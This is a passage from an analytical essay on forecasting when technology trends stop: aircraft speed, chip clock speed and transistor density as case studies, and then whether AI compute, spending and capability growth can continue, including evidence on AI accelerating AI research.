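2. **Must the inputs grow faster than the economy can supply them?** If spending grows by 15% a year and the economy by 3%, the share of the economy that the trend needs doubles about every six years.
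3. **Do buyers still gain from more?** What matters is whether they would rather pay for more of this metric than for something else.
4. **Is a successor technology ready?** A laboratory record isn't enough. The successor has to do the same job, and someone has to be paying to develop it.
5. **Do laws or side effects get in the way?** Noise, heat and danger can all stop people from using an improvement that engineers know how to make.

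An analysis of this kind can be more accurate than inside information. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalls that his 1975 calculation implied that growth should slow at once. He delayed the slowdown in his forecast by five years because he knew that Intel was about to launch a new type of memory chip that was much denser. Engineers then discovered that radiation from packaging materials corrupted the data in such chips, so Intel never sold them, and growth slowed immediately. Moore concluded that his mistake was using "too much information".

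The three cases below use only facts that people could have known at the time. They are still easier to judge now, because we know which facts to look for.

### Aircraft speed in 1965

The aircraft speed record was still far from the nearest limit set by the laws of nature. At its average growth rate since 1910, it would have taken 34 years to reach orbital speed. But it was close to the limit for jet engines. Engineers knew that a turbojet loses its useful thrust somewhere above Mach 3. If we put that limit at Mach 3.5, or about 3,700 km/h, the record would have reached it in less than two years at the same growth rate.

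The United States could have afforded a faster aircraft if the government had wanted one. It spent about $1.5 billion on its Mach 3 bomber, the B-70, and got two aircraft, but it was spending more than three times that amount every year on its space programme.

Demand for faster aircraft had already weakened. The US government, the main buyer, had cut back the B-70 and was turning to missiles, both clear signs that it was losing interest in speed. A forecaster who looked only at airliners would have seen the opposite, since governments were funding Concorde and its American rival. Platt was unusual in arguing that year that faster travel no longer changed much for passengers.

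The evidence on whether a faster aircraft would succeed the YF-12A was confusing. The X-15 had flown at more than 6,500 km/h, and Lockheed's X-7, an uncrewed ramjet test vehicle, had passed Mach 4 in the 1950s. Alexander writes that a smart engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h, but ramjets can go considerably faster. The record-holding aircraft used turbojets, which worked partly like ramjets at top speed. But as far as the public knew, no government was building a faster crewed aircraft that could take off on its own. The US had also cancelled the X-20, a rocket-launched spaceplane, in December 1963.

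Side effects mattered for airliners but not for the speed record. In 1964 US military jets made sonic booms over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. An air force can avoid such complaints by flying over desert.

### Clock speed in 2000

At the end of 2000, the fastest desktop processor ran at 1.5 GHz, and clock speeds had grown by almost 40% a year since 1986. Transistors in laboratories could switch much faster than that, so the switching speed of silicon gave no reason to expect clock speeds to stop rising.

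Heat did. Intel's Pentium of 1993 used about 15 watts and its Pentium 4 of 2000 about 55, which is growth of roughly 19% a year. An affordable fan and heat sink in a desktop computer could remove perhaps 100 to 150 watts. The trend would therefore have reached the limit in

$$\frac{\ln(100/55)}{0.19} \approx 3 \text{ years} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{\ln(150/55)}{0.19} \approx 5 \text{ years}$$

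or between about 2004 and 2006. Clock speeds did stop rising at about that time. The warning was public, too. In 1999 Fred Pollack of Intel showed a conference a chart on which processors already gave off more heat per square centimetre than a hot plate and were approaching a nuclear reactor.

But a forecaster who trusted the industry's roadmap could have dismissed the problem. The roadmap assumed that designers would continue lowering the voltage to well below one volt, which would have kept heat under control. To doubt this, a forecaster had to know how steeply leakage rises as voltage falls. The physics was old, but few people outside chip design understood it.

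Buyers wanted faster computers and manufacturers advertised clock speed, so a forecaster who checked only demand would have been reassured. A more careful forecaster would have asked how else designers could provide performance. Running a chip faster usually requires a higher voltage, so its power can rise with the cube of its clock speed. Doubling the speed could then take eight times the power, whereas adding a second core only doubles it. IBM had already announced a server processor with two cores. Buyers still wanted performance, but raising the clock speed was becoming an inefficient way to provide it.

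No faster successor to silicon was ready. Gallium arsenide, whose transistors can switch faster than silicon ones, had been an expensive failure in supercomputers. No law restricted clock speed, and it depended on much the same inputs as transistor density.

### Transistor density in 2000

Chipmakers in 2000 were printing lines about 0.18 micrometres wide, or roughly 900 silicon atoms. Shrinking the lines to ten atoms would take 13 doublings of density, which is 26 years at one doubling every two years. The size of atoms was therefore no reason to expect the doubling to stop soon.

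The limit of the printing method seemed much closer. *limits of computing*, a magazine column from about 1997, estimated that ultraviolet lasers and optical tricks could print lines no narrower than about 0.1 micrometres. Reaching that limit from 0.18 would take only 1.7 doublings, or a little over three years. The proposed successors, which used X-rays, electron beams or extreme ultraviolet light, weren't ready for mass production. By these two tests, progress would stop around 2004.

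Moore was more worried about money, and he expected progress to slow because companies couldn't afford to go faster. A typical machine for Intel's first factory cost about $12,000 in 1968, and he expected a production machine to cost $12 million within a couple of years. The newer machine would process hardly any more wafers per hour, although each wafer had 16 times the area, so equipment would cost about 60 times as much per unit of silicon. Chip sales had been about 0.1% of world output in 1986, and if they kept growing at the same rate, they would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. Moore said he would be surprised by a share much above 1%.

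Moore was largely right about the cause but too early. Chip sales grew more slowly after 2000 and made up only about half a percent of world output in 2005, yet density kept rising for another 15 years at close to its old rate. One reason is that far fewer companies kept competing, so each could spread the cost of a new process over more chips.

Buyers still gained from every increase in transistor density, since it made chips cheaper and let designers add functions. No law or side effect stood in the way of smaller transistors as such.

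### Why so many announced limits were wrong

The alarm about printing methods was one of many. For *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) interviewed more than 100 people in the lithography industry and found that experts had been confidently predicting the end of optical methods since 1977. Trade magazines announced electron beams as a practical production tool in 1977 and X-rays as "Optical's Heir" in 1982. IBM invested more than $1 billion in X-ray lithography, but manufacturers kept using light.

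The predictions rested on a real law of optics. The narrowest line a machine can print is

$$\text{line width} = k\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and $k$ depends on the rest of the process. A wider lens prints finer lines, but the image stays sharp only over a depth of $0.5\,\lambda/NA^2$. Chipmakers wanted that depth to be three times the line width, so that small errors in focus wouldn't ruin the pattern. With $k = 1$, this requirement gives

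$$\frac{0.5\,\lambda}{NA^2} = 3\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}, \quad \text{so} \quad NA = \frac{0.5}{3} = 0.167$$

The shortest wavelength that experts thought practical was 240 nanometres, which put the limit at 1.44 micrometres.

The law of optics was correct, but experts applied it with numbers from 1970s practice. Chipmakers learned to control focus so well that they needed a depth of only one line width, which allowed an aperture of 0.5. Nikon and Canon made lenses that experts had thought impossible, and better light-sensitive coatings lowered $k$. The table shows how the limit changed with these numbers. The last row describes machines in use around 2010, which filled the gap between lens and wafer with water.

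| | Wavelength (nm) | $NA$ | $k$ | Limit (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions of the late 1970s | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Wider lenses | 240 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Better coatings, in research | 240 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Around 2010 | 193 | 1.35 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

By 1994 experts had lowered their estimate of the limit of optical lithography to about 0.2 micrometres and expected a replacement within three or four years. The next year, Moore could see no way for conventional optics to print features smaller than 0.18 micrometres. He admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level", but thought that this time the materials were a fundamental problem. Chipmakers were below 0.18 by about 2001 and below 0.1 by about 2004. Hogan (2002), in *How Low Can You (Optically) Go?*, still reported a conventional wisdom that fundamental changes were coming. Manufacturers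 did not begin mass production with extreme ultraviolet light until about 2019. By then they were using the older light to print lines about 0.02 micrometres wide, by exposing the same layer several times.

Most of these failures repeated one mistake about one technology, so they aren't independent evidence that every announced limit is wrong. Henderson also points out that a success would have been misleading, because if X-rays had taken over on schedule, historians could have said that the wavelength of light had made this inevitable.

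### Which tests gave useful warnings?

The table compares the result of each test with what happened to the trend over the following ten years.

| Test | Aircraft speed, 1965 | Clock speed, 2000 | Transistor density, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of the present design | Correct warning | Correct warning | False alarm |
| Inputs | No warning | Weak warning | False alarm |
| Buyers | Correct warning | Falsely reassuring at first sight | Correctly reassuring |
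| Successor | Unclear | Correct warning | False alarm |
| Laws and side effects | No warning | No warning | Correctly reassuring |

Laws of nature gave no useful warning for any of the three trends. The limit of the existing design was the most informative test for aircraft speed and clock speed, but the most misleading for transistor density. The cases differ in whether anyone had a strong reason to pay for moving that limit. Every chipmaker wanted finer lines, and lens makers competed to provide them. But air forces were turning to missiles instead of faster aircraft, and chip designers could get more performance from a second core than from an elaborate cooling system.

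So a nearby design limit is a much stronger warning when buyers have a cheaper alternative. Three cases can't establish this as a rule, particularly since the idea came from them. But it also fits rocket launches, which became much cheaper once commercial buyers cared about price.

Checking inputs and laws worked poorly here partly because of the cases chosen. For airliners, the sonic boom tests of 1964 were a correct warning of the bans that followed. The cost of chip factories eventually slowed the growth in chip density, so a forecaster looking 25 years ahead instead of ten would have been right to worry about it.

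### From tests to probabilities

A forecaster can combine the trend's age, the base rate and these tests in one estimate. The procedure below extends Sevilla and Erdil's approach, in which the yearly risk of ending is unknown and survival is evidence that it is low. The chance that a trend of age $t$ lasts another $s$ years is

$$P(\text{lasts}) = \left(\frac{b+t}{b+t+ms}\right)^a$$

Here $a$ and $b$ describe what the forecaster believes about trends in general, and $m$ is a multiplier for the test results. With $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $m = 1$, the formula is Lindy's law. With $a = 2$ and $b = 20$, new trends last 20 years on average, as in the survey, but some are much more durable than others. These values give a seven-year-old trend a 13% chance of ending within two years, compared with 10% under a constant risk and 22% under Lindy's law.

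Take the aircraft speed record in 1965.

1. **Define an ending.** Suppose the trend ends when the record starts to grow at less than half its long-run rate of 6.3% a year and stays below that for ten years.
2. **Set the starting estimate.** Jets took over the record in 1945, so $t = 20$ and $b + t = 40$. Without any tests, the chance that the trend ends by 1975 is $1 - (40/50)^2$, or 36%.
3. **Apply the tests.** Double the risk for each clear warning, halve it for each clear sign of durability, and leave it alone if the evidence is mixed. The engine limit was close and nobody was paying to move it, which doubles the risk. The main buyer was losing interest, which doubles it again. The lack of a funded successor has the same cause, so it doesn't count separately. That makes $m = 4$.
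4. **Add any fixed dates.** The trend would have reached orbital speed by 1999, so it had to end by then.

| Ends by | Lindy's law | Starting estimate | With the tests | Share of probability in the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 20% | 21% | 56% | 56% |
| 1975 | 33% | 36% | 75% | 19% |
| 1985 | 50% | 56% | 89% | 14% |
| 1999 | 63% | 71% | 100% | 11% |

The formula alone gives a 95% chance that the trend ends by 1999, and the orbital limit raises this to 100%. The median end date is 1969, compared with 1981 for the starting estimate. The record's rapid growth actually ended with the YF-12A's flight in May 1965.

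The doubling and halving are matters of judgment and are easy to choose well in hindsight, so a forecaster should try other values. If only one of the two warnings counted, the chance of an end by 1970 would fall from 56% to 36%, and the median would move to 1973. Counting the trend's age from 1910 instead of 1945 would have almost the same effect. With Lindy's law alone, the earlier start date would cut the chance of an end by 1970 from 20% to 8%.

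Transistor density is a harder check of the formula. Counting from 1959, the trend was 41 years old in 2000. If rising costs doubled the risk and eager buyers halved it, the formula gives a 43% chance of a slowdown by 2020. A forecaster who also believed the alarm about optical lithography would have got 64%. The procedure can't correct a misreading of the evidence, but it keeps one wrong test from producing near-certainty.

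It also helps to write down in advance what would change the forecast. In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey criticises AI forecasters for extending curves without saying what would make them give up the method. In 1965, a forecaster could have committed to halving their estimate of the risk that the trend would end if a government ordered a crewed aircraft designed to take off unaided and fly at Mach 5, and to raising it if the United States decided not to put the YF-12A into production.

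## What do these tests say about current trends in AI?

The one clear warning sign for AI from these tests is that spending on computing, and the electricity to run it, can't keep growing at today's rates much beyond 2030. A plateau before then looks unlikely, because customers keep buying more and AI has begun to speed up AI research.

### Compute and capabilities in late 2026

Compute, the calculation used to train or run AI, is growing several-fold a year. According to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that training compute for notable models doubles every five months, growing 5.3-fold a year, while the electrical power for training doubles every year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown 3.3-fold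 a year since 2022. The computing power sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* by Josh You of Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will also slow to 2.5-fold a year.

The leading developers are expanding faster than the market. According to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

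The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI, into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. This straight-line rise is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons because the scale has no natural unit.

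Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The trend predicted 168, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. Its score was at the top of Epoch's 90% range, so a score this high would come up about one time in 20 if the old trend still held. One such score is weak evidence of a speed-up. Someone looking for a slowdown could have cited Epoch's data from 1 September, when no later model had beaten the 162.5 scored by Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June.

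### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

Better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and saw results for models it hasn't released. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main published measurement, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which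 would exaggerate the speed-up. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

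The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In this account, the industry's speed-up in 2024 was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic's may be the same jump from reasoning training, a year later.

Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. The table uses the best model each company had released at the start and end of each period.

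| Company | Period | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to August 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to April 2026 | 16 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | September 2025 to November 2026 | 24 |

Anthropic's rate rose by a factor of 1.9, the same as in METR's internal data. If the data stop at Claude Fable 5 in June, the rate is 22 points a year, so the latest model isn't responsible for the whole change. Two facts count against nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, seven months before the speed-up, and since the speed-up its models have improved 1.5 times as fast as OpenAI's did after 2024. Neither is decisive, since a company can release a reasoning model long before it does reasoning training on a large scale.

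Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but says that unreleased models don't fit that pattern. If reasoning training caused a one-time change, Anthropic's rate should stay near 24 points a year or fall, whereas it should keep rising if AI is doing more and more of the research.

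### How long can spending keep growing?

The $700 billion that six large data centre operators are spending in 2026, double the 2025 figure, is about 0.6% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. If spending grows at a continuous rate $r$ and world output at $g$, the share rises from $s_0$ to $s$ in

$$T = \frac{\ln(s/s_0)}{r - g}$$

years. The table assumes that world output grows by 5% a year, including inflation.

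| Growth in spending | Years to reach 1% | Years to reach 5% | Years to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% a year (the 2026 rate) | 0.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 50% a year | 1.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 25% a year | 3.1 | 12.3 | 16.3 |

The world invests about a quarter of its output, in everything from houses to power stations. If these six companies' spending kept growing at the 2026 rate, it would make up a fifth of that investment by about the end of 2029. Epoch AI, which puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, similarly writes that building computing capacity faster would require "dramatic economic changes".

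The leading developers have so far avoided this limit by taking a growing share of the world's compute, though most of it still goes to others. Epoch AI expects that they may hold a much larger share within a few years. Their compute could then grow only as fast as total production, which is currently growing 2.5-fold a year, instead of three- or fourfold a year.

Growth in AI computing depends on chips, memory and electricity. A Stanford course page gives rough growth rates of 45% a year for chip production, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy capacity, and concludes that usable compute can grow by only 15% a year, the rate of the slowest-growing input. Actual growth has been many times faster, partly because AI companies can take electricity and factory space from other users. Once AI is the main user of both, there will be too little left to take for this to continue.

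Electricity supply could start to limit AI's growth in the early 2030s. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, cites a projection that American AI data centres will grow by 58% a year, from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030. Another five years at that pace would take them to 500 gigawatts, more than all American customers use today. Operators are already adding capacity faster than the grid can supply power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). If the efficiency of AI systems keeps improving by 34–40% a year, the projected power would allow compute to slightly more than double each year until 2030. After that, growth would have to come mostly from better chips. Recent gains in chips relied heavily on a switch to using fewer bits for each number, and that switch is nearly complete.

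The laws of nature don't limit current AI trends on this timescale. Newsroom America reports that today's computers are about 35 orders of magnitude slower than the theoretical limit. At 3.3-fold growth a year, closing that gap would take about 67 years.

### What slower compute growth would do

Time horizons have been doubling about every four months, and a simple calculation shows how much a compute slowdown might affect that pace. Suppose half of the progress comes from training compute and half from better software, such as new training methods. When compute growth slows, software progress may continue at the same rate, or it may slow in proportion because researchers need compute to test their ideas. The table gives the doubling time of the horizon in both cases.

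| Growth in training compute | If software progress continues | If it slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3-fold a year | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2.5-fold a year (as fast as new capacity) | 5 months | 7 months |
| 1.5-fold a year (constant spending, better chips) | 6.5 months | 17 months |

Even if spending stopped growing, horizons would still double at least every year and a half. The main uncertainty is how much software progress depends on compute. The even split is also an assumption, and the proportional relationship may not hold far outside the range of past data. Still, a shortage of money or power would probably cause a slowdown like that of chips after 2003, not a plateau like that of aircraft speeds.

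Training data could run short too. Datasets for language models double every eight months, according to Space War, which means they grow tenfold in a little over two years. The supply of text written by people grows much more slowly. Reasoning training avoids this shortage because a model can learn from its own attempts at a problem, but it works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

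### Reasoning training and AI researchers

Reasoning training was a successor technology. Epoch AI found that the yearly gain on its capabilities index nearly doubled after April 2024, from 8 points to 15, and that time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. The index sped up five months before the first reasoning model, so reasoning training may not fully explain the change, although the dates of such shifts are imprecise.

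The next successor may be AI that does AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting if progress has doubled.

1. Progress comes from compute and software. If compute grows as before, software alone has to supply the extra speed. If it used to supply half the progress, it must now improve three times as fast, because $0.5 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
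2. Software progress depends on researchers' labour $\ell$ and on compute for experiments $c$. If both matter equally, its speed is proportional to $\sqrt{\ell c}$. With $c$ on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is about tenfold.

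Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold gain, which is consistent with this. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

Much of the argument depends on the second step. With the square root, extra labour can make up for scarce compute without limit. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, extra labour soon achieves nothing. Kwa, who works at METR and says that colleagues there disagree with his assumptions, has modelled a similar bottleneck within researchers' own work. By Amdahl's law, if essential tasks other than coding used to take half their time, even instant coding can at most double their output.

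Direct measurements of the gain are poor. METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI made software developers 19% slower. METR (2026) thinks AI probably helps developers more now, but calls its newer data "only very weak evidence" of how much. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

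Chips are a useful precedent because engineers have designed them with the help of computers for decades, so each generation helped to create the next. Yet the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, because the problems became harder faster than the tools improved. A supporter of Cotra's view can reply that those tools did only part of the work, while AI may eventually do all of it. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so this is the part of the case that outsiders are least able to judge.

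### Do buyers still want more?

Demand for AI is clearly growing. The combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, extrapolated from recent months, rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026 (You and Bye 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd 2026) reports that revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate when it was written. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart 2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Usage has also grown, and Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

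But $105 billion in revenue is only 15% of what the six operators are spending. The comparison is rough, because their data centres also run other services and are meant to last for years. If revenue triples each year while spending doubles, revenue would catch up in nearly five years, by which time spending would exceed 10% of world output. If revenue grows fivefold each year instead, it would catch up in about two years. Until then, investors are covering the gap, so they could end the spending trend by losing patience, even if customers remain enthusiastic.

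There is less evidence on laws. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) mentions political pressure in its headline, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the unredacted METR report. No American law limits the size of training runs. Since 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart and colleagues, such a law alone could slow the whole trend, as the American ban on supersonic flight over land did for airliners.

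### Do the benchmarks measure useful ability?

AI could also keep improving on benchmarks while its usefulness levels off. In November, METR expanded its tests to include tasks that require judgment. It asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed these more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

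Revenue is the best reply to this objection, since businesses wouldn't pay this much for models that are good only at tests. But it isn't conclusive, because much of that money may pay for programming, where computers can check the results. Slower progress on work that is hard to check would also weaken the case for faster growth. Choosing a research direction takes judgment, and feedback on the choice can take months. If AI improves quickly at coding but slowly at judgment, human researchers will remain the bottleneck, and progress will stop accelerating once it reaches the fastest pace they can manage.

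### Where the comparisons hold

The aircraft speed record rose fastest in the decade before it stopped rising, so AI's recent acceleration doesn't show that the trend will last. But the main buyer of fast aircraft was losing interest by 1965, while AI companies can hardly meet demand. AI can also help engineers develop the next models, whereas faster aircraft didn't help them design the next aircraft.

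Chips are a closer comparison. In both cases, growth is the product of several factors, some of which will run out before others, and sustaining it takes exponentially growing inputs. But research effort on chips grew by about 7% a year, a rate that could continue for decades, while spending on AI is doubling every year and will be limited by the size of the economy within several years.

The formula from the previous section can turn these judgments into rough probabilities. Here, the trend counts as over if the best ECI score rises by less than 7 points a year for three years. Seven points a year is about the pace before reasoning models. The trend's age is measured from 2019, the start date Alexander uses. Strong demand halves the formula's risk until the end of 2030. After that, today's evidence about buyers no longer counts, and limits on money and electricity double the formula's risk.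 AI's contribution to research is too contested to change the risk either way.

| Trend ends by the end of | No tests | With the tests | If inputs already double the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 24% | 13% | 40% |
| 2033 | 37% | 40% | 57% |
| 2036 | 47% | 57% | 67% |

The multipliers are guesses, and the formula covers only the risk of slowing. A forecaster who finds Cotra's argument convincing also needs to estimate the chance that progress speeds up first. If the computing power sold each quarter stops doubling every year, the input limit has arrived early. If Anthropic's score keeps rising by more than 24 points a year without faster growth in its compute, AI is probably contributing more to the research.
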